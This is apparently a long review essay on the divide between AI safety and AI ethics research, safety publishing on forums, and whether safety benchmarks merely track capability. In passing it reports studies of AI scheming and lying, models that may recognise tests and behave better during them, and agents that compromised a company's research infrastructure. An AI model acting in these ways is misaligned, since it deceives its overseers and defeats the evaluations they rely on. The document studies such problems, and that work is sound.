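Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how separate the two fields are. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of their 114 safety or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model classified as mainly about one of the two subjects. A paper whose keywords all came from one list counted as pure safety or pure ethics, and the rest counted as mixed. They classified authors the same way, by the keywords in all their papers. They then built a co-authorship network of the 4,564 authors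 with more than one paper.

Their main measure was homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Here it means the share of co-author links that join two people from the same field. It was 73.5% for links involving a safety author, 68.2% for links involving an ethics author, and 83.1% overall. The overall figure is higher because a link between the fields counts against each field separately but only once in the total. For every 100 such links, the first two percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics:

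(277 + 214) ÷ (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

The match is exact, so the figure can't include links to mixed authors, who made up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller describe the result as more than four in five collaborations, but it seems to mean four in five of those among authors who had written only one kind of paper. That is still a real division, since about half of those links would stay within a field if people chose co-authors without regard to subject. But the figure leaves out the mixed authors, who are the most likely to connect the two fields.

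Roytburg and Miller also asked how much of the connection between safety and ethics depends on a few people. For each pair of one safety author and one ethics author, they found the shortest chain of co-authors and checked whether it passed through the authors with the most links. They compared the result with those from two artificial networks. One kept every link but shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics", and the other kept each author's number of links but rewired them at random.

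| Share of safety–ethics chains passing through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

About 46 people carry more than half of the shortest connections between safety and ethics researchers. They would carry nearly as many if the field labels had no relation to who works with whom. Most of this reliance on a few people therefore comes from how researchers collaborate in general, with a few prolific authors connecting everyone else, and only a little is specific to the division between safety and ethics.

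The distances between authors also only partly fit the idea of two closed camps. Five or fewer links connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. The figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety authors but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors, so an ethics author is slightly less likely to be within five links of another ethics author than of a safety author.

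The choice of conferences probably affects all these numbers. Two of the twelve specialise in ethics and supplied 1,349 of the papers, while the closest to a safety conference, on secure and trustworthy machine learning, supplied 112. The sample leaves out forum posts, company reports and papers put online without peer review, so it misses much of the community Ahmed and her colleagues described. It probably also includes many machine learning researchers who work on robustness and have never been involved in that community.

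The keywords can also misclassify papers. "AI governance" is on the ethics list, so a paper about regulating catastrophic risks can count as ethics. "Explainability" is on the safety list, so a fairness researcher who studies explanations can count as a mixed author. When Roytburg and Miller tested the lists on hand-labelled papers, the safety keywords wrongly matched 41% of the papers they should have rejected, and the ethics keywords wrongly matched 56%. The language model then removed most of the irrelevant papers, but the keywords still determined which field a paper belonged to. Roytburg and Miller have since released their code and data, so other researchers can try different lists.

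Co-authorship also can't show who reads whose work, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge. They think two arguments keep the fields apart. Many ethics researchers say that speculation about extinction takes money and attention away from people AI is already harming. Some engineers reply that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a model. Both complaints are partly about priorities, and people can write papers together often and still disagree about those.

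### Safety as a property of whole systems

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology thinks AI safety researchers have mostly ignored the lessons of system safety, an engineering discipline that has dealt with hazards in software-based systems for decades. Its practitioners look for hazards in the whole arrangement of machines, operators, managers and rules, and try to remove or control those hazards through design and management.

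*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the first full International AI Safety Report, by 96 experts. That report defined the safety of an AI system mainly as avoiding harmful outputs, and it defined a system as including models, filters and interfaces but not the people using them. Dobbe argues that nobody can judge safety from those components alone, because accidents often come from the way components and people interact.

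Dobbe's argument depends on a distinction between reliability and safety that he takes from the engineer Nancy Leveson. A component is reliable if it consistently does what it should, but reliable components can make up a dangerous system. For example, an accurate facial recognition program does more harm than a poor one when the user wants to persecute a minority. A safe system can also contain unreliable components. AI weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but crews receive live measurements and are trained for sudden changes in the weather. Dobbe therefore thinks that methods such as RLHF may make a model more reliable, but that developers can't claim it is safe on the basis of those methods alone.

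Dobbe also applies what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Physical materials limit what an engineer can build, but software developers can keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands what the program should do. He considers large generative models the extreme case, because their developers sell them for almost any purpose without being able to explain how they work. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, and that people should build something simpler for many safety-critical jobs.

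Recent events support part of this. When agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure, the company tightened the restrictions on its training service, which changed the system around the models. But the weather example works because a pilot can compare the forecast with the sky. Someone supervising an AI on work too difficult for them to check can't make such a comparison, and alignment researchers worry about this situation most. Companies have also already deployed general-purpose models in a vast number of settings. A hospital can analyse the hazards of its own system, but it still needs to know how the model is likely to behave, which only work on the model itself can establish.

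Dobbe acknowledges that the International AI Safety Report included system safety among its recommended approaches, though not in its executive summary. Safety researchers had also known the comparison with safety-critical engineering since long before that. A participant in the 2013 discussion of MIRI's strategy used it to argue for a different kind of machine, while Dobbe uses it to argue for different organisations, training and rules around the machine. That part of the engineering tradition had much less influence on the field.

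Dobbe's explanation for this is that computer scientists and software engineers dominate AI development and naturally use their own tools when they think about safety. If he is right, safety research failed to draw on other fields because it was too close to capabilities research, which doesn't fit the usual picture of separation.

### Evidence about people

The same technical habits may explain why safety researchers seldom study people directly. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about research that collects data from people, for example through interviews, experiments or fieldwork. Researchers in every discipline valued such work more than they practised it. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less than the others. When asked how to study particular risks,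 they also had a weaker preference for research with people than those who study AI in its social setting.

Bo and colleagues illustrate the danger with the history of explainable AI. Researchers built tools to explain models' decisions, assuming that explanations would help people work with AI. Others tested this on users and found that explanations could make people rely on AI too much and make worse decisions. A safety researcher who assumes that a human reviewer will catch a model's errors could make a similar mistake.

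Disciplinary prejudice is only one reason for the shortage. Respondents rated lack of time and lack of money as the biggest obstacles. One interviewee had to abandon an experiment that would have cost $300,000, while another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. The division between fields is also less rigid than it looks, since 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one research area. But Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, so their sample probably overrepresents people who like working across fields.

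### A broader field than its reputation

All these criticisms assume a view of who counts as a safety researcher. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) surveyed mainly peer-reviewed research and found that the field is much closer to ordinary engineering than its reputation suggests. The review searched two academic databases, followed references from 11 influential papers, and narrowed 2,783 candidate papers to 383.

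Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning unusual or corrupted data that make a system fail. Other papers covered deliberate attacks, poor monitoring, and machines that try dangerous actions while learning. The smallest group concerned undesirable behaviour, such as an agent resisting correction or tampering with its own reward, and included the few papers directly about existential risk. Most of the papers proposed practical algorithms and tested them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see this research as a continuation of older work on reliability in aviation and nuclear power. They worry that presenting AI safety as a project about extinction will drive away researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and lead people who doubt the predictions to resist safety measures.

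The review's method favours this conclusion. One of the three main search terms was any word beginning with "robust", which brings in many papers on noisy data. The database search ended on 1 November 2023, before most of the research on today's AI agents, and the review excluded the forums where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these limits. Their review is good evidence that many engineers were doing safety work, but it doesn't show that the community Ahmed studied was learning from them.

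Whether AI safety is separate from AI ethics depends partly on how "AI safety" is defined. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simple view that any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI is safety research. By that definition, a study of biased hiring software is safety research, and the division between safety and ethics is a division within safety. But they argue that this view conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations describe their work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore found a broad field partly because they included people whom the safety community had not thought of as members.

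### Forums instead of journals

Scientists normally rely on peer review, in which other specialists examine a paper before a journal or conference publishes it. Safety researchers have often published on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Forum, a researcher must earn existing members' trust, usually by posting good work on LessWrong. The moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough.

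Celia Ford's Transformer article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* gives the fullest account of the advantages and drawbacks of separation. The main advantage is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier "is like three years in the rest of the world". Forum posts are free to read and attract detailed, good-natured discussion within days. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. Mainstream machine learning researchers now often post papers online before peer review too, so safety researchers aren't unusual in avoiding the delay.

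In 2023 David Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing at machine learning conferences. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. The first reason is the most worrying, because the critics most likely to find a basic mistake are often people an author would not think to ask.

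Ford reports two cases where the separation may have done damage. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network produces its answers, keep reinventing existing methods because they don't take part in the mainstream conferences. Other researchers criticised studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They compared these studies with attempts about fifty years ago to teach apes language, where researchers who hoped for a particular result read too much into what they saw. They said most papers on scheming came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. They took the risk seriously and wanted more rigorous evidence for it.

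Rediscovering a method wastes time, but over-interpreting an experiment is worse, because companies and governments may act on the conclusion. Peer review wouldn't necessarily prevent either. A conference that sends a paper on scheming to other people who study scheming will get much the same opinions as a forum would. Specialists from other fields would help more, and a forum could invite them too.

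Ford's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also pays for much of the work she criticises, which makes her criticism somewhat more credible. Readers of Transformer were divided. One thought most of the criticism was a few years out of date, and pointed out that safety researchers work in companies, government institutes, universities and nonprofits, and take very different approaches. Another, who wanted a more balanced article, said that most participants in MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, publish at a major conference. These comments are anonymous and not backed by data, but they fit Ford's own account of the subject's growth in universities.

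### Whether universities left them any choice

Safety researchers can reasonably say that the universities rejected them first. Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, told Ford that until quite recently most academics dismissed people who worried about existential risk from AI as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared the suspicion to what people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. This matches the recollection in an earlier section that AI departments disliked speculation about the far future.

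The defence explains well why the field began outside universities, but less well why parts of it stayed there. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, and applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years. There are newer practical obstacles, such as the cost of computing power and the difficulty of getting access to the best models. But neither these obstacles nor machine learning professors' dismissal of AGI as a fantasy explains the distance from ethics and system safety, because anyone could still read Leveson's textbooks.

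The community's own behaviour also caused some of the suspicion. Krueger wrote that confident, poorly supported claims on LessWrong led established researchers to think its members didn't know how little they knew. Each side therefore had reasons to avoid the other, and could take the other's avoidance as confirmation of its suspicions.

### Joining the fields through shared problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh returned to the division in 2026 and proposed a way to reduce it. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* suggests that researchers start with problems both fields already study, without first agreeing on politics or moral philosophy. To find such problems, the pair compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers, sorting them by the risks they addressed and the remedies they proposed.

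Roytburg and Miller found that AI safety and AI ethics research overlap in several areas, including unreliable benchmarks, opaque models, weak governance and malicious use. Researchers in both fields use autoencoders, a tool for finding patterns inside a neural network. Ethics researchers use them to find bias in what a model has learned, and safety researchers use them to find concepts that might explain its behaviour. A joint project could look for both in the same model. Roytburg and Miller also suggest a benchmark that requires a model to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards while treating different groups fairly.

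The study also identified what each field could learn from the other. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system will affect in designing it, a practice almost absent from the safety papers. Safety researchers monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which the ethics papers didn't investigate. The two fields can also use the same methods for different purposes. Ethics researchers mostly want explanations so that someone can hold a system's operators to account after it fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. A tool that serves one purpose may be useless for the other, so two teams working on the same problem may need different solutions.

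Safety and ethics papers have become more similar in their text over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics papers. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound alike. Their categories also depend on one person's reading of titles and abstracts, and they took the ethics papers from just two conferences.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't expect work on shared problems to settle every disagreement. Some proposals from the two fields may be incompatible, and a compromise could weaken both. They therefore want researchers to record which disagreements joint work can't resolve, so that people know where research has to give way to political negotiation.

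## Can safety progress be measured apart from capabilities?

People who argue about separating safety research from capabilities research usually assume that they can distinguish progress in the two. Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule for choosing projects requires a score for each, and Ngo's criticism that alignment researchers mainly advanced capabilities requires an estimate of total progress in each. Researchers can now compare the two for some properties of an AI system, but not yet for the effects of a piece of research on the world, which are the subject of most of the dispute.

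### One result, several effects

Ngo had questioned the boundary in an essay written before *What just happened?*, arguing that "alignment" and "capabilities" are useful for describing AI systems but much less useful for classifying research. A system that writes excellent code and deliberately hides a flaw in it is capable but misaligned, while one that tries to help and keeps failing is aligned but not capable. A research result has no fixed category, because people can use it in many ways and often discover those uses only later.

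Safety progress can be hard to separate from capabilities progress, as in scalable oversight. Critic models have found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. They help people catch a misbehaving model, but they also produce cleaner training data, which can make the next model more capable. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard may regard most existing alignment work as useless or harmful.

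Ngo adds that most machine learning research belongs in neither category, because it improves performance on narrow tasks and has little bearing on AGI. If so, comparing 300 safety researchers with 100,000 people in machine learning, as one estimate did, overstates the imbalance.

Ngo instead proposes classifying research by its approach. He would reserve "alignment research" for work that aims at rare, worst-case misbehaviour and tries to understand what goes on inside a model. Work that improves average performance by engineering, such as scaling, is at the other extreme, and RLHF falls in between. This avoids having to predict a project's effects, but it doesn't measure progress. Interpretability fits his criteria well, yet he acknowledges that it may also help developers get more capable behaviour out of their models.

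Andrew Critch objects to placing research on a single line from safety to capabilities, because he thinks whether work makes humanity safer and whether it brings AGI sooner are separate questions. He argues that advances in safety almost always bring AGI sooner, because once companies have a better way to make a system do what they want, they quickly use it to release products and build tools faster. Such advances can also make people less safe, since an obedient model will obey someone who wants help building a dangerous one. And bringing AGI sooner might sometimes make people safer, if it uses up an overhang.

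Critch bases his "almost always" on experience rather than data. But the objection holds if there are even some cases where safety, capabilities and progress toward AGI don't move together, and RLHF is probably one. A method could improve every safety score, leave every capability score unchanged, and still bring AGI closer by making AI easier to sell. Tests on models can't detect that effect, because they can show only whether a model's safety varies separately from its capabilities.

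### Reducing capability to one number

Ren, Basart and colleagues conducted the first large study of this question in *Safetywashing* (2024), their term for presenting gains in capabilities as gains in safety. They examined which safety benchmarks make this easy. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers.

The researchers tested 27 base models, which had only been through pretraining, and 26 chat models. They used 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as school mathematics, medical exams and common sense, and then proceeded in three steps:

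1. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.
2. They looked for the weighted sum of the 12 scores that spread the models out as much as possible. Statisticians call this the first principal component, and its value for each model became that model's capability score.
3. They scored the models on each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated how closely the order of the models matched their order on capability.

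In symbols, where each z is a rescaled benchmark score and each w is its weight:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

This single number captured 70.8% of the variation in scores on the 12 benchmarks among chat models and 78.3% among base models. No single number could have summarised the benchmarks that well if they had measured unrelated abilities. The number also correlated strongly with the amount of computing power used in training (about 0.96 for base models).

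The third step uses Spearman's rank correlation. With n models and no ties, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

The result is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when they are exactly reversed, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability, with 5 the most capable. On one safety benchmark they rank 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4. The differences are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24 ÷ 120 = 0.8. On another benchmark they rank 4, 2, 5, 1 and 3. The squared differences add up to 26, so the correlation is 1 − 156 ÷ 120 = −0.3. A company that only made its models more capable could expect them to look safer on the first benchmark but not on the second.

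### Which safety scores followed capability

Ren and colleagues counted a correlation below 0.4 as low. For comparison, any two of their capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other among chat models. Several well-known safety benchmarks exceeded that:

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability, chat models |
|---|---|
| Answering questions about long texts (QuALITY) | 0.89 |
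| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Conversation quality, as judged by a model (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 0.78 |
| Users' votes between two chatbots (Chatbot Arena) | 0.62 |
| Social bias (three benchmarks) | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, attempts to bypass safeguards (three methods) | −0.43 to −0.28 |
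| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures (MACHIAVELLI) | about −0.5 |
| Not repeating the user's own opinions (sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (WMDP) | −0.88 to −0.81 |

They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. Hendrycks had helped create both ETHICS, which tracked capability, and MACHIAVELLI, which didn't, so the results don't simply favor the group's own work. But the proportion depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. Few people who fear losing control of AI would accept votes on Chatbot Arena as a test of alignment. GPQA is on the list because its creators hoped researchers would use it to study whether people can supervise a system that knows more than they do. Such an experiment would measure how well the supervisors did, whereas a model's raw score mostly measures its knowledge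 of science. The high correlations are a good reason to distrust a company that offers these scores as evidence of safety, but they don't show that the problems of alignment and oversight go away as models improve.

Ren and colleagues give the example of Google DeepMind, which reported scores on part of BBQ, a test of social bias, as a safety result, although those scores had a correlation of 0.77 with capability. The questions in that part include text that makes the right answer clear. BBQ's creators added them for comparison with the ambiguous questions that test for bias.

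The results on calibration show how a small choice of formula can mix safety with capability. A common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between a model's stated confidence and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. For a yes-or-no prediction it splits into two parts:

Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is always 95% confident but right only 80% of the time is badly overconfident, yet it gets a better score of 0.0225 + 0.16 ≈ 0.18. Across chat models, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 0.96, while a measure based only on the first part had a correlation of 0.20. Researchers can safely use the Brier score to compare two methods on the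 same model. Ren and colleagues observe, though, that other researchers tend to forget such conditions once a benchmark becomes popular. They recommend measures that exclude capability by design.

WMDP, the weapons benchmark, consists of questions about biology, chemistry and computer security, and a model gets a better safety score by answering fewer of them correctly. Because it is a capability test with the scoring reversed, its safety scores correlate negatively with general capability almost by definition. This is useful because a company can't make its model look safer on WMDP by making it generally smarter, but the test doesn't measure an aspect of safety that is unrelated to capability.

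### What the correlations leave out

A high correlation between safety and capability scores has at least three possible explanations. The safety benchmark may actually measure knowledge, as TruthfulQA largely seems to. Greater capability may itself make models safer, as when a more accurate model makes fewer dangerous mistakes. Or the companies that build the most capable models may also put the most work into safety. Only the first would make the benchmark's label misleading, and the correlation alone doesn't show which explanations apply.

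The third point is that newer models tend to be more capable and also benefit from more years of safety research. A reader raised it in a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a forum post about the study. The reader added that the weapons correlation would reverse if companies began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, and that someone could lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to include. adamk, one of the study's co-authors, agreed that the correlations don't establish causes and depend on the models chosen, but defended them as a practical starting point for asking which problems will persist as models grow.

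The study's appendix shows how much the choice of models matters. For the same human-written jailbreaks, the correlation between resistance and capability was −0.79 among base models but −0.31 among chat models. The difference therefore comes from the models, probably from how companies train them after pretraining. The sample was also small. Even with 26 unrelated models, a benchmark that had nothing to do with capability would produce a correlation beyond ±0.39 about one time in twenty. Some of the models were also related, since eight of the 26 were different sizes of Qwen1.5.

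A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues state. Scores assigned by coin toss would also have a correlation near zero.

A correlation between capability and safety across models also can't show the effect of a single technique. Suppose a new training method raised every model's safety score by ten points without changing capability. The order of the models wouldn't change, so the correlation would stay the same and wouldn't reveal the improvement. A method that raised both capability and safety could go undetected in the same way.

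This matters because adamk and colleagues conclude from the study that safety researchers should leave closely correlated properties to capabilities researchers and work on the rest. That advice makes sense if capability itself produces the improvement. But if safety training produces it, and the best-funded companies simply do more of that training, the improvement could stop when safety researchers move on. The post's ideal is to find training methods that make as many safety properties as possible improve along with capability, but success would produce the same correlations that the study treats as a warning.

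### Newer measurements

Later studies have separated safety from capability more convincingly by designing tests that distinguish the two. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) did this for honesty. They gave a model a task with a reason to state something false, for example about the American poverty rate in 2020. They then asked it neutral questions about the same fact to find out what it believed, and counted a lie when its statement in the task contradicted those answers. A model that stated a mistaken belief therefore counted as inaccurate but honest.

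Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively with accuracy (0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). The honesty figure may exaggerate the decline, because the scoring never counts a model as lying when it evades the question or has no consistent belief, and weaker models may lack consistent beliefs more often. Even so, the result is strong evidence that a model does not become honest just by learning more.

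Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, separated the two in plans for robots. In one task, someone asks a robot to put down a knife while a child is nearby. A plan that leaves the knife on the table achieves the goal but is dangerous, and one that puts it in a drawer is safe. A program checked each plan against fixed rules, so the result didn't depend on another model's judgement. Across 23 models, the share of tasks with a safe and workable plan was very close to a simple product:

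safe plans ≈ plans that work × plans that avoid danger

Between Llama models with 3 billion and 405 billion parameters, the share of plans that worked rose from 0.5% to 52.5%, while the share that avoided danger rose only from 41.4% to 52.0%. Multiplying these shares gives safe plans on 0.2% of tasks for the small model and about 27% for the large one. The large model would still have reached about 22% with no improvement in avoiding danger, so most of its apparent gain in safety came from making plans that work. Three proprietary reasoning models avoided danger much more often, in 71% to 81% of cases, so this kind of safety can improve. But the study's results don't show what in the companies' training was responsible.

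Attempts to repeat the broader comparison have produced mixed results. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested whether models choose to use dangerous capabilities and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of the models. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, found that larger models were safer in all five model series it examined. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how well models apply human rights to people's actual lives, found almost no such benefit among much newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

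These studies' results may be compatible. Safe medical advice depends partly on knowing medicine, so capability could help more there than with noticing how an answer might harm someone socially. And *JMedEthicBench* compared model sizes within a series, whereas the two Claude models also belong to different generations.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, give the best reason not to rely heavily on any single correlation. They tested up to 22 models on AI agent safety benchmarks. With seven models, there seemed to be a trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

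The study measured capability by scores on two knowledge tests. These scores had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The second correlation weakened to −0.16 after more models were added. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and safety averaged close to zero, and models with similar capability differed in safety depending on the developer. The study had only a few models per developer, but these results are what one would expect if companies' choices affect safety separately from capability.

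A lack of ability can also look like safety. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks, scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries the task and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses.

### Safety is several things

The comparison also assumes that safety is a single thing that can be compared with capability. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of these for the main analysis. Capability benchmarks generally ranked models similarly even when they were supposed to measure different abilities, while safety benchmarks often ranked them differently even when they were supposed to measure the same thing. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with other benchmarks of the same kind, though the correlation with capability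 was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour.

In one question from the bias benchmark BBQ, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons poorly, and accuracy on BBQ tracked scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than scores on other bias tests. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge tended to rank models similarly, and sharing this scoring method predicted agreement better than measuring the same concept did. Desai and colleagues didn't remove the effect of general ability before comparing benchmarks, which may explain part of the agreement they found.

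Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible conclusion by a different method in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They collected 192 models' answers to eight safety benchmarks and estimated how much each question revealed about a model. A single underlying trait explained 47% of the differences between models, which was a poor fit. Three traits explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles requests that are harmful only in context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a company can improve its score on one safety benchmark by making its model worse on another. The study didn't include capability benchmarks, so it doesn't show how separate these traits are from capability. But it suggests that an overall safety score, and any ratio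 of safety to capabilities based on one, would hide much of how models differ in safety.

### Why it is harder to show that something is absent

A few clear successes are enough to show that a model can do something, which is usually what capabilities researchers want to show. Safety researchers often want to show that a model won't do something, even under pressure, and no number of successful tests quite establishes that. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) treats this as a basic difference between the fields. A score of 99.9% would be excellent on most benchmarks, but for a safety claim, the 0.1% of cases that failed are the most informative.

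If a model fails with probability p on each test, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1,000 tests and a failure rate of 0.3%, that chance is about 5%. So a model that passes all 1,000 tests could still fail 0.3% of the time, or 3,000 times a day if people use it a million times a day. Navaie cites the aircraft design target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but only as an analogy, because nobody has the data to set such a figure for AI. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion by testing alone would take about three billion tests without a failure.

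The calculation is also too optimistic because it assumes that the tests resemble real use. People can make an unlimited variety of requests to a general-purpose model, and Navaie argues that no finite set of tests can cover them. Attackers look for the cases that testers missed. A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it, which would make a clean result weaker evidence of safety. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They told models to be extra cautious on only some of the test questions, and caught at least 80% of these cases by looking for unlikely combinations of right and wrong answers. However, they had written the instructions themselves, and a capable model that hid its behaviour without being told to might be much harder to catch.

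The distinction between presence and absence only roughly matches the one between capabilities and safety. Showing that a model can't help someone build a weapon is also a claim about absence, although the subject is a capability. And one successful jailbreak is enough to show that a safeguard can fail. Claims of safety are hard to establish and easy to refute, and the opposite is true of claims of ability. So researchers who count only demonstrated results will tend to see more progress in capabilities, even if safety is improving just as fast.

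Navaie proposes a stricter standard of evidence that includes independent checks. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to disprove its main claim. Only one person coded the papers, and because the sample was so small, the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as 28%.

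### Experiments that would do better

The most useful experiment would test one technique at a time. A company would take several copies of the same base model, train some with the technique and some without it at the same cost, and measure safety and capability in both groups. Several copies are necessary because results vary between training runs. If the technique halved the rate of lying under pressure, and capability changed no more than it normally does between runs, that would be safety progress apart from capabilities. The company would need to repeat the experiment at several model sizes and let outsiders choose safety tests that the technique's developers hadn't seen.

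An easier test would be to run the same benchmarks on models released since 2024 and see whether that year's correlations predicted which scores improved. If capability alone drives the closely correlated scores, those should have risen most. Sycophancy would be especially informative, because adamk and colleagues guessed that it would start to improve with scale, as truthfulness had. Companies would also have to disclose which models they had trained specifically to be less sycophantic.

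Benchmarks also need checking against what happens after release. Companies have records of both test scores and real incidents, and could publish how well the scores predict the incidents. If models with better scores don't cause fewer serious incidents for the same amount and kind of use, the scores aren't measuring the safety people care about, no matter how weakly they correlate with capability.

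None of this would answer Critch. To learn whether a safety technique brought AGI closer, someone would have to know how much earlier the technique let the company release its product, how much more the company sold as a result, and what it and its competitors did with the money. Company records might show the first two. The third depends on what would have happened otherwise, a question Christiano, Habryka and Ngo had already been unable to settle.

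## What the separation did to money, people and research priorities

Grants, staff and papers are easier to count than the effects of research. Counting them helps test another claim about the separation, which is that the field's own donors and training programmes decided what safety researchers studied. If so, funding for a topic should have arrived before most of its researchers, and topics that donors ignored should have stayed small.

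### A genealogy of the field

In July 2026 a researcher released a genealogy of AI safety, built from 323 events between 2005 and June 2026. The events involve 129 actors, including institutes, donors, companies and governments. An event can be the founding of an organisation, a publication, a grant or a public statement. For each event, the researcher recorded the year, actor, research direction, any money involved, a source and a level of confidence. They also searched arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, for keywords from 23 research directions and counted the matches each year.

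Foundations and strategy, which covers agent foundations, forecasting and philosophical work on humanity's future, fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%. But that fall is from six of nine events to about five of the 82 that aren't about money, so philosophers and theorists may have been roughly as active as before while everyone else did far more. Nearly all the early events are also the founding of organisations, so they are better evidence of which institutes people started than of what those institutes studied.

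The collection is also uneven because the researcher relied on retrospectives for the early years but searched original sources in much more detail for 2024 and 2025. Some of the apparent growth therefore comes from better searching, as the researcher warns.

Money is a better guide than the number of events. In the genealogy, governance grants rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, a 46-fold increase. The rise was uneven, because in 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), three times the total for 2023. Governance grants had already reached $10.3 million in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that November, so donors were funding governance research before the public or most governments took much interest in it. This is one of the clearer signs that separate funding affected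 what people studied.

### Who paid

Until 2020, almost all the grants in the genealogy came from philanthropists, above all Open Philanthropy. The researcher concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, when Britain put £100 million into its new taskforce and other countries began to follow. Over the whole period, though, the government entries total about $339 million and the philanthropic ones about $415 million. Some of the government entries are also budgets for future years, such as Canada's 50 million Canadian dollars over five years.

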